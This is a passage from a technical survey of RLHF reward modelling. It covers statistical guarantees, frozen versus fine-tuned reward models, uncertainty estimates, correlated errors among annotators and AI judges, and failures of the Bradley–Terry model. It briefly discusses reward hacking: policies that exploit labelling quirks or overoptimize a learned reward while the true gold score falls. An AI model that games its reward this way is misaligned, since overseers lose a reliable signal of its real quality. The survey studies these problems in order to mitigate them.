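$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \ell(\theta^\star)\|^2_{(\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}} + \lambda I)^{-1}} \le \frac{1}{4n} \sum_j \frac{s_j}{s_j + \lambda},$$

where the $s_j$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}}$. The sum is the *effective dimension*. A direction in which the data vary much more than $\lambda$ adds almost 1 to it, and a direction in which they vary much less adds almost nothing. If the $j$-th eigenvalue is $1/j^2$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, the effective dimension is about 157 however many billions of weights there are, and dividing by 100,000 and taking the root gives 0.04. The term $\lambda B^2$ in the bound is the price, and it is small only if the true weights are not too long. The calculation also needs features that stay put.

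### Fine-tuning as a linear model in the gradients

Activations below the last layer are not the only candidates for $\phi$. If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, from $\theta_0$ to $\theta$, then

$$r_\theta(x, y) \approx r_{\theta_0}(x, y) + \nabla r_{\theta_0}(x, y)^\top (\theta - \theta_0).$$

The reward is then linear in the change of weights, and its features are the gradients of the starting network, which are fixed by definition. The starting reward is a known offset that leaves the loss convex. The inner products of these gradient features form the *neural tangent kernel*. This argument is the best defence of the fixed-features premise, because every layer can change while the model stays linear, so the theorem still applies. The model's dimension is the number of trained weights, so the defence works only if the effective dimension is small.

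Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested the approximation on 14 language tasks with RoBERTa-base and 16 or 64 examples per label. On 12 tasks, a kernel classifier built from the starting gradients achieved at least 90% of the performance of fine-tuning. On eight, fine-tuning itself consistently behaved like the linear model. The thresholds were generous, since the linearized network had to recover only half of fine-tuning's improvement. On some tasks, the gap between the kernel classifier and fine-tuning was only 3 points when a prompt turned the task into filling in a missing word, but reached 16 points without the prompt.

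The accompanying theorem covers very wide networks that can already solve the task when prompted well. Malladi and colleagues note that a task with a randomly initialized output head cannot meet this condition, and scalar reward models usually start with such a head. A generative judge that answers "1" or "2" through its pretrained output layer is closer to the theorem's setting, at least until reinforcement learning trains it to reason at length. Both kinds of model normally learn from far more data than these experiments used.

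A developer can push fine-tuning toward the linear regime when it is not already there. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$ that pulls the weights back to their starting values. With this penalty, the distance the weights travel stays below a constant divided by $\mu$, whereas their bound without it grows in proportion to training time.

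The experiments tested this penalty on RoBERTa-base with low-rank adapters. On the grammaticality task CoLA, a penalty of strength 10 cut the distance the weights moved from 0.96 to 0.35 and the gap between the network's outputs and those of its linearized version from 1.47 to 1.12. Accuracy stayed near 79.6% but dropped to 74.6% at strength 50. On the sentiment task SST-2, strength 10 cut the distance by 87% but the output gap by only 17%, and weak penalties made the gap larger than it was with no penalty. The penalty evidently keeps the weights near their starting values more reliably than it makes the network linear. The theory also assumes squared loss, and neither study involved training a reward model. The tangent-kernel defence is therefore plausible but unproven for reward models, and ordinary training does not include the penalty that would support it.

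### Frozen and trained reward models compared

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tested this directly on Google's gemma-2b-it. For the frozen model, they trained only a nonlinear head. For the ordinary model, they also trained the network, through low-rank adapters. For the regularized model, they trained both in the same way but kept the original language-model head, attached to the same hidden states, and trained it to make the preferred responses more probable. The features can still change, but they must remain useful for generating text. The table gives accuracy in percent on held-out pairs from the training source, Unified-Feedback, and on two unfamiliar sets.

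| Comparisons | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Trained | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | Regularized | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Trained | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Regularized | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Trained | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
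| 400,000 | Regularized | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 comparisons, training the features instead of keeping them fixed raised accuracy by 3.9 points on familiar data and lowered it by 3.7 on HHH-Alignment. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to the randomly initialized head, which can distort pretrained features while it is still learning. Their evidence for a loss out of distribution is thin. The two models tie on MT-Bench, and HHH-Alignment has only about 220 comparisons, so they differ by about eight comparisons there. With 40,000 training comparisons, the model with trained features scores higher on all three sets.

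Fifty times as much data raised the frozen model's accuracy on familiar pairs by 1.6 points, compared with 6.0 for the trained model, and the frozen model had stopped improving by 40,000 examples. One would expect this if the features are fixed but the head cannot represent the true reward using them, because the estimate would then settle early on the wrong reward.

The regularized model does best throughout. In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the preferred responses in the text-generation loss with ordinary pretraining text, which carries no information about preferences. With 40,000 comparisons, this version kept half of the gain on HHH-Alignment and nearly all of the gain on MT-Bench. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from preserving the features, and the rest from extra training on preferred responses.

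The difference also extends to policies. In gold-reward experiments with 20,000 comparisons, best-of-n selection reached an average gold score of 1.5 with the regularized 7-billion-parameter reward model and 0.5 with the ordinary one. When Yang and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the gold score kept rising under the regularized reward models but began to fall early under the ordinary ones, even as the learned reward kept rising.

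A more direct way to limit movement is to penalize the squared distance between the hidden states of the trained and the original network. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied this penalty to 8-billion-parameter reward models trained on labels from a smaller teacher model. Their method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons of accuracy gains on familiar and unfamiliar datasets. Even with the penalty, one Qwen model trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset was more accurate than its teacher on that dataset but 2.6 points less accurate than the teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

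In the newest test, training the full network beat freezing it even though data were scarce. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model and 15,000 curated pairs. Full training scored 68.6% on Multimodal RewardBench, compared with 57.7% for a linear head on the frozen network. On a second benchmark, after overlap with the training data was removed, the scores were 72.7% and 67.2%. But a head on the frozen network reached 68.2% on the first benchmark when it was trained on image captions paired with deliberately corrupted copies. The loss from freezing therefore depends heavily on which comparisons are used to train the head. These were single runs, so small differences mean little.

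Li and colleagues also had to decide which layer to freeze. The best layer was four below the last in the 2-billion-parameter model and twelve below the last in the 8-billion-parameter one. They needed a labelled benchmark to find it, so $\phi$ was not strictly known in advance. This has little effect on the theorem, because choosing among 28 layers only adds $\log 28$, about 3.3, to the term $\log(1/\delta)$.

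### What a linear head can read

Moving features would matter less if preference training hardly changed what a linear head can extract. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that linear probes on pretrained models and on the same models after preference optimization mostly differ in accuracy by less than 3 points. Accuracy varied far more between datasets, at about 75–80% on Nectar and 58–62% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports a similar accuracy of about 61% on HH-RLHF. These probes show that a pretrained network already contains usable information about preferences, but its features may still have changed during training. The optimized models in the first study were also policies, which are trained differently from reward models.

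Annotators agree on about 63% of the HH-RLHF pairs, but this does not establish the first study's claim that its result is close to the limit set by noisy labels. If two annotators each depart independently from the majority view on a quarter of the pairs, they agree about 63% of the time, and a perfect predictor of the majority view matches 75% of the labels. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports 66% for a linear reward model on Anthropic's data, against 62% for a fully fine-tuned GPT-2. Because GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, this is weak evidence for linear heads, but it is reasonable evidence that 62% is not the ceiling.

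Whether to use a linear head is a separate choice, and the results conflict. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) raised accuracy on VL-Reward Bench from 71.2% to 76.5% by replacing a linear head with a two-layer one, but accuracy with a four-layer head was only 69.1%. In Yang and colleagues' tests with 400,000 comparisons, the regularized 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better on RewardBench with a linear head.

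### Uncertainty computed from the last layer

Changes in the features during training undermine the confidence set more than they reduce accuracy. The usual measure of a response's uncertainty is the coverage factor from the standard guarantee, applied to that response alone: $u(x, y) = \|\phi(x, y) - v\|_{(\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}} + \lambda I)^{-1}}$.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) presents a method of this type, which estimates uncertainty from only the reward model's final-layer embeddings and penalizes uncertain responses during policy training. A developer can compute $\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}}$ from the final features after training, so that the matrix matches the features. But the network has already adapted $\phi$ to the same labels, so the feature differences $z_i$ depend on the labelling errors. Those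 errors then no longer need to cancel, and the confidence set can be too small. Training may also map an unfamiliar response to nearly the same features as a familiar one, and $u$ will then be low when it should be high.

The formula also leaves out a source of error. Write the reward as $w^\top h_\psi(x, y)$, with last-layer weights $w$ and inner weights $\psi$. Small errors in both change the reward by approximately

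$$h_\psi(x, y)^\top \delta w + w^\top \frac{\partial h_\psi(x, y)}{\partial \psi}\, \delta\psi,$$

and the last-layer covariance covers only the first term. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes these cases by how far the parameters must move to reverse whether a response scores above the average of its group. To first order, the distance over all the weights can never exceed the distance over the last layer alone, so an analysis of the last layer makes rankings look safer than they are. Adding equal random noise to every feature is no substitute for the missing term. It produces the same variance in reward for every response, and so cannot single out the unfamiliar ones.

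The omitted error can be large. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) describes ten reward models trained under identical conditions, with scores on a scale from 1 to 20. Their scores for a typical preferred response had a standard deviation of about 2. Some of this variation is harmless because it shifts the scores of both the preferred and rejected responses equally. But the gap between the two scores also varied between runs, with an average variance of 2.37 on chat and 0.09 on reasoning. If the features were fixed and each run minimized the same regularized loss exactly, all ten models would give the same scores.

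*How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026), a study from outside RLHF, notes that last-layer uncertainty is hard to interpret when the features and the covariance change together, so its analysis freezes the network. In that setting, further training of a covariance based on the curvature of the loss mainly changed its scale, not its orientation. This suggests that a single correction factor might sometimes be enough, but that may not hold when the features also change.

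Some recent designs deliberately change the features during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) freezes the reward model's own network but feeds the policy's hidden states, which change at every step, to its head. This design raised win rates on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2 to 8.0 points over the same algorithm with an ordinary reward model. However, the same response can receive different rewards at different steps, so a covariance computed before policy training no longer describes the inputs to the head.

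A developer who wants a valid confidence set can make the premise true by splitting the data. The developer trains the network on half of the comparisons, freezes its features, and refits the last layer on the other half. Given the first half, the features are constants, and the theorem applies to the second. With 100,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, halving the data raises $\sqrt{d/n}$ from 0.20 to 0.29. The guarantee still depends on whether some linear function of the learned features gives the true reward, which the split cannot ensure.

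## Independent labels: annotators, annotator pools and AI judges

The standard guarantee assumes that labels are *conditionally independent* given the pairs. This means that one label's residual $V_i$, the gap between the label and its predicted probability, carries no information about another's. Labels on similar pairs may still tend to agree.

Zhu and colleagues need this premise to bound the noise in the gradient, whose expected squared size is

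$$\frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i,j} \mathbb{E}[V_i V_j] \; z_i^\top (\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}} + \lambda I)^{-1} z_j.$$

The sum has $n^2$ terms. Independence makes every term with $i \neq j$ zero, so only $n$ terms remain and the total shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. If residuals are correlated, the other terms remain too, and they add up when the feature differences point the same way. For example, an annotator who likes long answers more than most people do produces positive residuals when the first response is longer and negative ones when it is shorter. Each of these residuals pushes the weight on length upward, even though they may average to zero.

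Real datasets violate the assumption of independent labels in three ways. Developers derive several pairs from one ranking, one person labels thousands of pairs, and a single pool of workers, guideline or AI judge may influence every label in the dataset.

### Pairs cut from one ranking

Labellers for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise labels, which cannot be independent because if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits of information, whereas 36 unconstrained labels could carry 36 bits.

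OpenAI kept all the comparison pairs from one prompt in a single batch. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the comparisons were "very correlated within each labeling task", and a reward model trained on shuffled pairs overfitted in one pass through the data. A footnote attributes this to repetition, because after shuffling, each of a prompt's $K$ responses can be used in $K-1$ separate updates, much like training for several epochs. Grouping the pairs stopped the overfitting and improved accuracy on held-out comparisons. It also saved computation, because the network processed each response only once. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that averaging within a prompt keeps long rankings from dominating. Otherwise, a ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

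This kind of overfitting comes from how the network is trained. If the features were fixed and the loss were minimized exactly, the order of the pairs would not affect the estimate.

Zhu and colleagues also prove a bound of the same form for pairs taken from rankings, provided that the rankings are independent of each other and follow the Plackett–Luce model. This model extends Bradley–Terry by treating a ranking as a sequence of choices, first of the best response, then of the best of the rest, and so on. In this bound, $n$ is the number of rankings, not pairs. InstructGPT's reward dataset had 33,000 training prompts, so $n$ is about 33,000, even though there would be nearly 1.2 million pairs if every ranking had nine responses. An estimate fitted to the pairs also has a larger asymptotic variance than one fitted to whole rankings, because splitting the rankings loses some information.

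### Many labels from one person

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and to save money it usually had only one of them label each comparison. Survey statisticians express the cost of such an arrangement as a *design effect*. If each group of $m$ labels has a correlation of $\rho$ between any two of its members, the variance of the overall average is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be with independent labels. The $n$ labels are then worth only

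$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones.

Suppose that 50 people label 2,000 pairs each and that $\rho = 0.02$. Their 100,000 labels are equivalent to about 2,440 independent labels. If each person labeled twice as many pairs, the figure would rise only to about 2,470. Dividing the original 100,000 labels among 1,000 people would raise it to about 33,600.

The formula is for a mean and only illustrates the case of a reward, which has a separate weight for each feature. The correlation may be close to zero for features that everyone values equally and high for features on which tastes differ. In the worst case allowed by the proof, correlation within each person's labels multiplies the bound on the expected noise by $m$, which replaces the number of labels in the bound with the number of people. For estimating a reward, the 100,000 labels are therefore equivalent to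 between 50 and 100,000 independent labels.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that nobody has measured $\rho$ for RLHF annotators, so the value of 0.02 is only an assumption. Indirect evidence suggests that it is not zero, because people disagree for reasons that are likely to recur. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets and found diverging preferences on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They sorted the causes into ten categories under four headings: underspecified prompts, response style, refusals and errors. The table gives the share of disputed pairs affected by each of the main causes, and a pair can have more than one.

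| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Disputes about refusals were also common in MultiPref but rare in HelpSteer2. The researchers who classified the pairs agreed only moderately (Cohen's $\kappa$ of about 0.6), so the percentages are approximate.

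If most disagreements were slips, the labels would be close to independent. But someone who prefers short answers is likely to prefer them in every batch. Suppose that people's weights on length vary around the population average with a standard deviation of $\tau$. Even with unlimited labels from each person, a reward fitted to 50 people will miss the average weight by roughly $\tau/\sqrt{50}$, or $0.14\tau$. Only more people can reduce this error. (What a single reward represents when tastes differ is a question about the Bradley–Terry model.)

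### Attention, fatigue and pay

An annotator's carelessness can do less harm than their taste, because independent random picks weaken the signal but don't create correlation between labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who considers each pair with probability $\eta$ and otherwise picks at random. If attentive people would prefer one response 73% of the time, an annotator with $\eta = 0.8$ chooses it about 68% of the time. The better response is still chosen more often, and more labels make up for the lost precision.

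Careless annotators are hard to identify, however. On three of four preference datasets, Liu and colleagues calculate that an expert would have to check between 100 and 500 labels per annotator, because the two answers in most pairs are close in quality. They propose giving annotators some pairs twice. A fully attentive annotator with stable preferences would always give the same answer, and one with $\eta = 0.8$ would do so 90% of the time. The method is cheap and needs no expert, but an annotator who always chose the longer answer would get a perfect score. It detects random errors but misses consistent ones, which are the errors that make labels dependent.

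The same difficulty limits financial incentives. Liu and colleagues compare a bonus that rises linearly with the score on such a check with a fixed bonus for passing a threshold. As the number $k$ of checked labels grows, the company's loss from not observing quality directly falls as $1/k$ under the linear bonus and more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{k \log k}$, under the threshold bonus. Both bonuses reward annotators for whatever the check measures. Paying them to agree with an expert could even make their errors more alike, if they learn to imitate the expert's tastes.

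An annotator's standards can also change over time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator in the PRISM dataset who scored the same neutral answer about Kanye West 87 once and 54 another time. Such changes do relatively little harm if each judgment varies independently, but fatigue could make neighbouring labels correlated. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people labelling sentiment and found that the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9 over successive batches. The trend was clear for two of the three, and agreement fell most steeply in the same late batches. This is only weak evidence about RLHF, because less varied texts would also produce longer runs and sentiment labels are not preferences.

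Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that distressing or stressful work could shift the preferences of many annotators at once, for instance towards answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They propose a plan for testing this but have no measurements yet. Their most direct test would need companies' internal records of what each annotator had seen.

### Errors that every label shares

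Their calculation is useful whether or not the hypothesis is true. If a fraction $f$ of the labels come from conditions that raise the probability of choosing a certain response by $\delta$, the average probability rises by $f\delta$, regardless of $\rho$. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, a probability of 50% becomes 53%, which adds 0.12 to the learned reward gap. Under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the favoured response by about 3.3. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of 53% more precise but does not move it closer to 50%.

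In the proof, an error shared by all labels gives the residuals a non-zero mean. The gradient at $\theta^\star$ then contains the average of $\mathbb{E}[V_i] z_i$, which does not shrink as $n$ grows, so the confidence set contracts around the wrong weights. The labels may still be independent given the guideline, since annotators can follow it independently and all make the same mistake. Because every label contains the mistake, developers cannot find it by analysing the dataset more carefully and need labels from another source.

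InstructGPT is a plausible example. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labellers' instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and told them to reward epistemic humility. The researchers suspect that this last instruction is partly why the model hedged too much on simple questions.

Evaluating a policy with the labellers whose data trained it will not expose such errors. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) called this practice "perilous", because training rewards the policy for exploiting peculiarities of the labelling process. To evaluate InstructGPT, OpenAI also recruited labellers who had produced no training data. They came from the same vendors as the training labellers, so they were a better check on individual tastes than on habits common to the vendors' workforces.

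### Experts, crowds and leaderboards

A second pool of annotators gives some idea of how large the shared errors might be. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the two pools in MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs. To avoid breaking ties within a pool, Jha focused on the 2,885 pairs on which each pool was unanimous. Each label was either a win for one response or a tie. The experts and crowdworkers gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. In human judgments from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts differed on 30.5% of 246 comparable items and chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

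These figures do not show that the pools have different preferences. Suppose every annotator in both pools has an 80% chance of choosing the more popular response. When two annotators from one pool agree with each other, and two from the other pool do too, the pairs would still choose opposite winners about 11% of the time. The models' win rates are better evidence. Switching pools changed them by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons on average, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of at most 1.2 if the differences were independent. The pools probably do differ, but not by much on average.

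The ranking of the six models was the same under both sets of labels, in both datasets. Reversals in opposite directions largely cancelled out, and most of the gaps between neighbouring models in MultiPref were larger than the remaining shift. One gap was only 0.8 points, and Jha estimates that those two models had a 38% chance of changing places. The chance of at least one change across the whole ranking was 28%. With more models in the same range of win rates, the gaps narrow and this probability rises to 86% for ten models and 99.97% for twenty. This extrapolation assumes evenly spaced models and independent, normally distributed shifts, but for six models it matches the result from resampling the real data.

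### Correlated errors among AI judges

With an AI judge, one labeller can produce the entire dataset. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early comparison of AI and human feedback, normally used a single model, PaLM 2 Large, for the AI labels, with one prompt for each task. Small choices about the judge then affect every label. When Jha had a judge give its verdicts on 500 items in two output formats, the answers matched on only 47.2% of them. Among the answers that switched from one response to the other, 146 switched in one direction and 3 in the other. More labels from the same judge would not average out such a shift.

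A panel of different models may only partly fix this, because the models' errors can be correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, a test set with known better answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.44, so the nine votes were worth about two independent ones. The majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, all the judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would predict fewer than one.

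Difficult items, which could make even independent judges fail together, explain little of this result. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which humans disagreed to a similar degree, the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Asking the judges to reason first raised the unshuffled correlation to 0.46. Apart from one unstable method, more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Kohli also estimates that human panels are about twice as independent as the AI panel, but he does so by drawing each human label afresh from a common distribution, which leaves out the habits an annotator carries from one item to the next.

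*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports similar results with newer models. The table gives its results on 400 RewardBench pairs. The ten open-weight judges are five models, each used with two different prompts, and the mixed panel combines six frontier models with the five open-weight ones.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective judges | Majority accuracy |
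|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight judges | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Eleven mixed judges | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three models from different companies made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found, on general benchmarks, that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. In the table, the panel with the most correlated errors was still the most accurate because its judges made far fewer errors, so the table does not imply that developers should prefer weaker judges.

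A high effective number of judges can also be misleading. In another dataset, Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 20% of the reference labels, choosing pairs on which judges prone to position bias already supported the wrong answer. The votes then appeared less correlated, and the effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, although the panel's majority vote had become less reliable. These figures describe several votes on one pair and do not measure how often one judge repeats the same error across different pairs, which matters more for a dataset with one label per pair.

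Keeping only the pairs on which judges agree does not remove errors the judges share. In an experiment with small DPO policies, Hossain and colleagues found that errors which survived this filter lowered the policies' reward margins on held-out pairs once contamination reached 20%. The effect on preference accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. AI judges also favour models similar to themselves, according to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), so a policy could receive high scores for habits it shares with its judge.

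### When averaging works

Averaging over many items can remove most disagreement, as it did in the six-model rankings. This supports current practice when the goal is to estimate an average win rate or to rank a few models that are far apart, but not when the labels are used individually, such as to check an AI judge item by item or decide which pairs to send to an expert.

Reward modelling lies between these cases. Jha groups it with the uses that depend on individual labels, but does not test it. A reward model also averages, however, because labels on many pairs determine each weight. Disagreements unrelated to the features cancel, much as they do in a ranking, but disagreements about length or format do not cancel if the annotators as a group differ from the people whose preferences the developer wants to learn. A reward model also has fewer labels to average over for each weight. MultiPref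 has about 1,700 comparisons for each of its six models, but would have fewer than three for each feature of a reward model with 4,096 features.

A developer can find which parts of a reward depend on a few annotators by refitting the reward model without one annotator's labels at a time. This requires a record of who gave each label, which the public release of HelpSteer2 does not include.

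## Bradley–Terry as a model of human choice

Collecting more independent labels helps only if their average is right. The standard guarantee assumes that this average follows the Bradley–Terry formula, which combines several claims about how people choose, some of which can be false while others hold.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| One reward per response | The response with the higher reward wins more than half the time | A cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A |
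| Strong stochastic transitivity | If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as in the more one-sided of those two pairs | An outer pair, A and C, that is closer than one of the inner pairs |
| Logistic link | The log-odds of A over C are the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C | Log-odds that do not add up |
| Independence from irrelevant alternatives | The odds between two responses do not depend on what else is on offer | Odds that change when a third response joins the list |

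The Bradley–Terry model's additive log-odds imply strong stochastic transitivity, which rules out preference cycles. The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry formula to choices among three or more responses. Independence from irrelevant alternatives is a separate claim about those choices.

If a dataset has only two responses per prompt, no single prompt can test any of these claims, because any win rate strictly between 0 and 100% corresponds to some reward gap. A test on one prompt needs at least three responses and several labels for each pair.

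### Two groups and three responses

Suppose that half of the population gives responses A, B and C rewards of 3, 0 and −3, and that the other half is indifferent. Each group follows Bradley–Terry exactly, but the combined population does not.

| Pair | First group | Indifferent group | Everyone | Best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 95.3% | 50% | 72.6% | 67.0% |
| B over C | 95.3% | 50% | 72.6% | 67.0% |
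| A over C | 99.8% | 50% | 74.9% | 80.5% |

A win rate of 72.6% corresponds to log-odds of 0.976. Bradley–Terry doubles this to 1.95 for A against C, predicting that A wins 87.6% of the time. The true figure is 74.9%, because indifferent people keep every win rate below 75%, however much better one response is. When fitted to equal numbers of all three pairs, Bradley–Terry cannot match all three win rates and gives rewards of 0.71, 0 and −0.71. The population's average rewards are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the learned gaps are less than half the average gaps.

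Only the logistic link fails here. The preferences contain no cycle, strong stochastic transitivity holds, and the fitted reward ranks the responses correctly. The same win rates would arise if everyone had rewards of 3, 0 and −3 but picked at random half the time, like the inattentive annotators that Liu and colleagues model. With only one label per person, it is impossible to tell from the data whether people have different tastes or are labeling carelessly.

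### What the fitted reward measures

When Bradley–Terry is false, maximum likelihood returns the closest fit within the class, as with any misspecified model. For rewards that can take any value, one can say what this fit preserves. Let $p_{ij}$ be the population's win rate for response $i$ over response $j$, and let $w_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that involve this pair. With unlimited data, the estimate satisfies, for every $i$,

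$$\sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\, p_{ij} = \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\, \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

The fitted model therefore reproduces each response's total wins, but not the result of each pairing. If all pairs are equally common, a response with a higher reward has a larger sum on the right, so the rewards rank the responses by average win rate. Voting theorists call this the *Borda order*, after a rule that scores a candidate by how many rivals each voter ranks below it. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) credit the result to Siththaranjan and colleagues.

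*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which a Bradley–Terry fit goes against a majority. Two of five people prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green. Blue wins both of its pairings by three votes to two, but red gets seven votes across its pairings and blue gets six, because everyone prefers red to green. The Bradley–Terry fit predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time, although the true figure is 40%. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives red and blue equal probability, the optimal policy would choose red about 21 times as often as blue.

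The outcome also depends on green, which nobody ranks first. If the developer draws both responses in a pair independently from the same distribution, usually the policy's own output, the fitted reward ranks responses by their win rate against a random draw from that distribution. Red comes first if green makes up more than 20% of the draws, and blue comes first if green makes up less. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to similar options among the known defects of Borda. It also suggests that RLHF may produce bland answers partly because Borda favours responses that many people find acceptable.

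The result requires a reward that can give every response its own value. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that no linear rule can reproduce the Borda order in general. Xiao and colleagues point out that, with the linear rewards that the standard guarantee assumes, the fitted reward may even rank a response below one that everybody likes less.

### When the right order is enough

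Sun and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Bradley–Terry Models* that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. This is exactly true for best-of-n sampling, because any increasing transformation of the reward selects the same response. The choice of link also matters much less when only the ranking is needed. If a single reward and any increasing link generate the choices, and both responses in each pair are drawn independently from one distribution, then a response's win rate rises with its true reward, so the fitted ranking is correct even if the logistic link is wrong.

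This can fail when pairs are chosen in other ways. Suppose we add to the two-group example a response D that the first group considers far better than A, and compare it only with C. D can win at most 75% of those comparisons, so its fitted reward is at most 1.10 above C's. If the other comparisons are between A and B and between B and C, A's fitted reward is 1.95 above C's. The reward model then ranks A over D, although nobody prefers A to D.

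With a KL penalty, the spacing of rewards matters as well as their order. Suppose everyone has a reward gap of 3 between two answers to one prompt, while on another prompt half the population has that gap and half is indifferent. The average gap on the second prompt is 1.5, half as large as on the first, but the learned gap is 0.98, about a third as large. Changing $\beta$ rescales both gaps by the same factor, so it cannot correct their ratio.

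### Choices among more than two responses

Independence from irrelevant alternatives fails whenever two options are nearly the same. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, give the example of guessing someone's favourite pet. If half of all people prefer dogs, adding "feline" to the options "dog" and "cat" should leave the probability of "dog" at one half, but a model with equal rewards for all three words predicts one third.

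One experiment tested the consequences with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 gave short answers, and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to prefer a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer in about 70% of queries, whether a query contained one answer from each model or one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

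Xu and colleagues trained reward models on 800 pairwise comparisons and on 800 four-way choices between one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. The model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test comparisons. The model trained on four-way choices was right less than half the time and tended to score GPT-3.5 higher. The standard choice model treats the three GPT-4 answers as separate options, so it predicts that GPT-3.5 would win only a quarter of the choices if all four answers were equally good. If GPT-3.5 wins 30%, it therefore gets a higher reward than GPT-4, and the fitted rewards predict that it would win 56% of direct comparisons. The experiment used one prompt and no human annotators, but the arithmetic applies to any population divided in this way.

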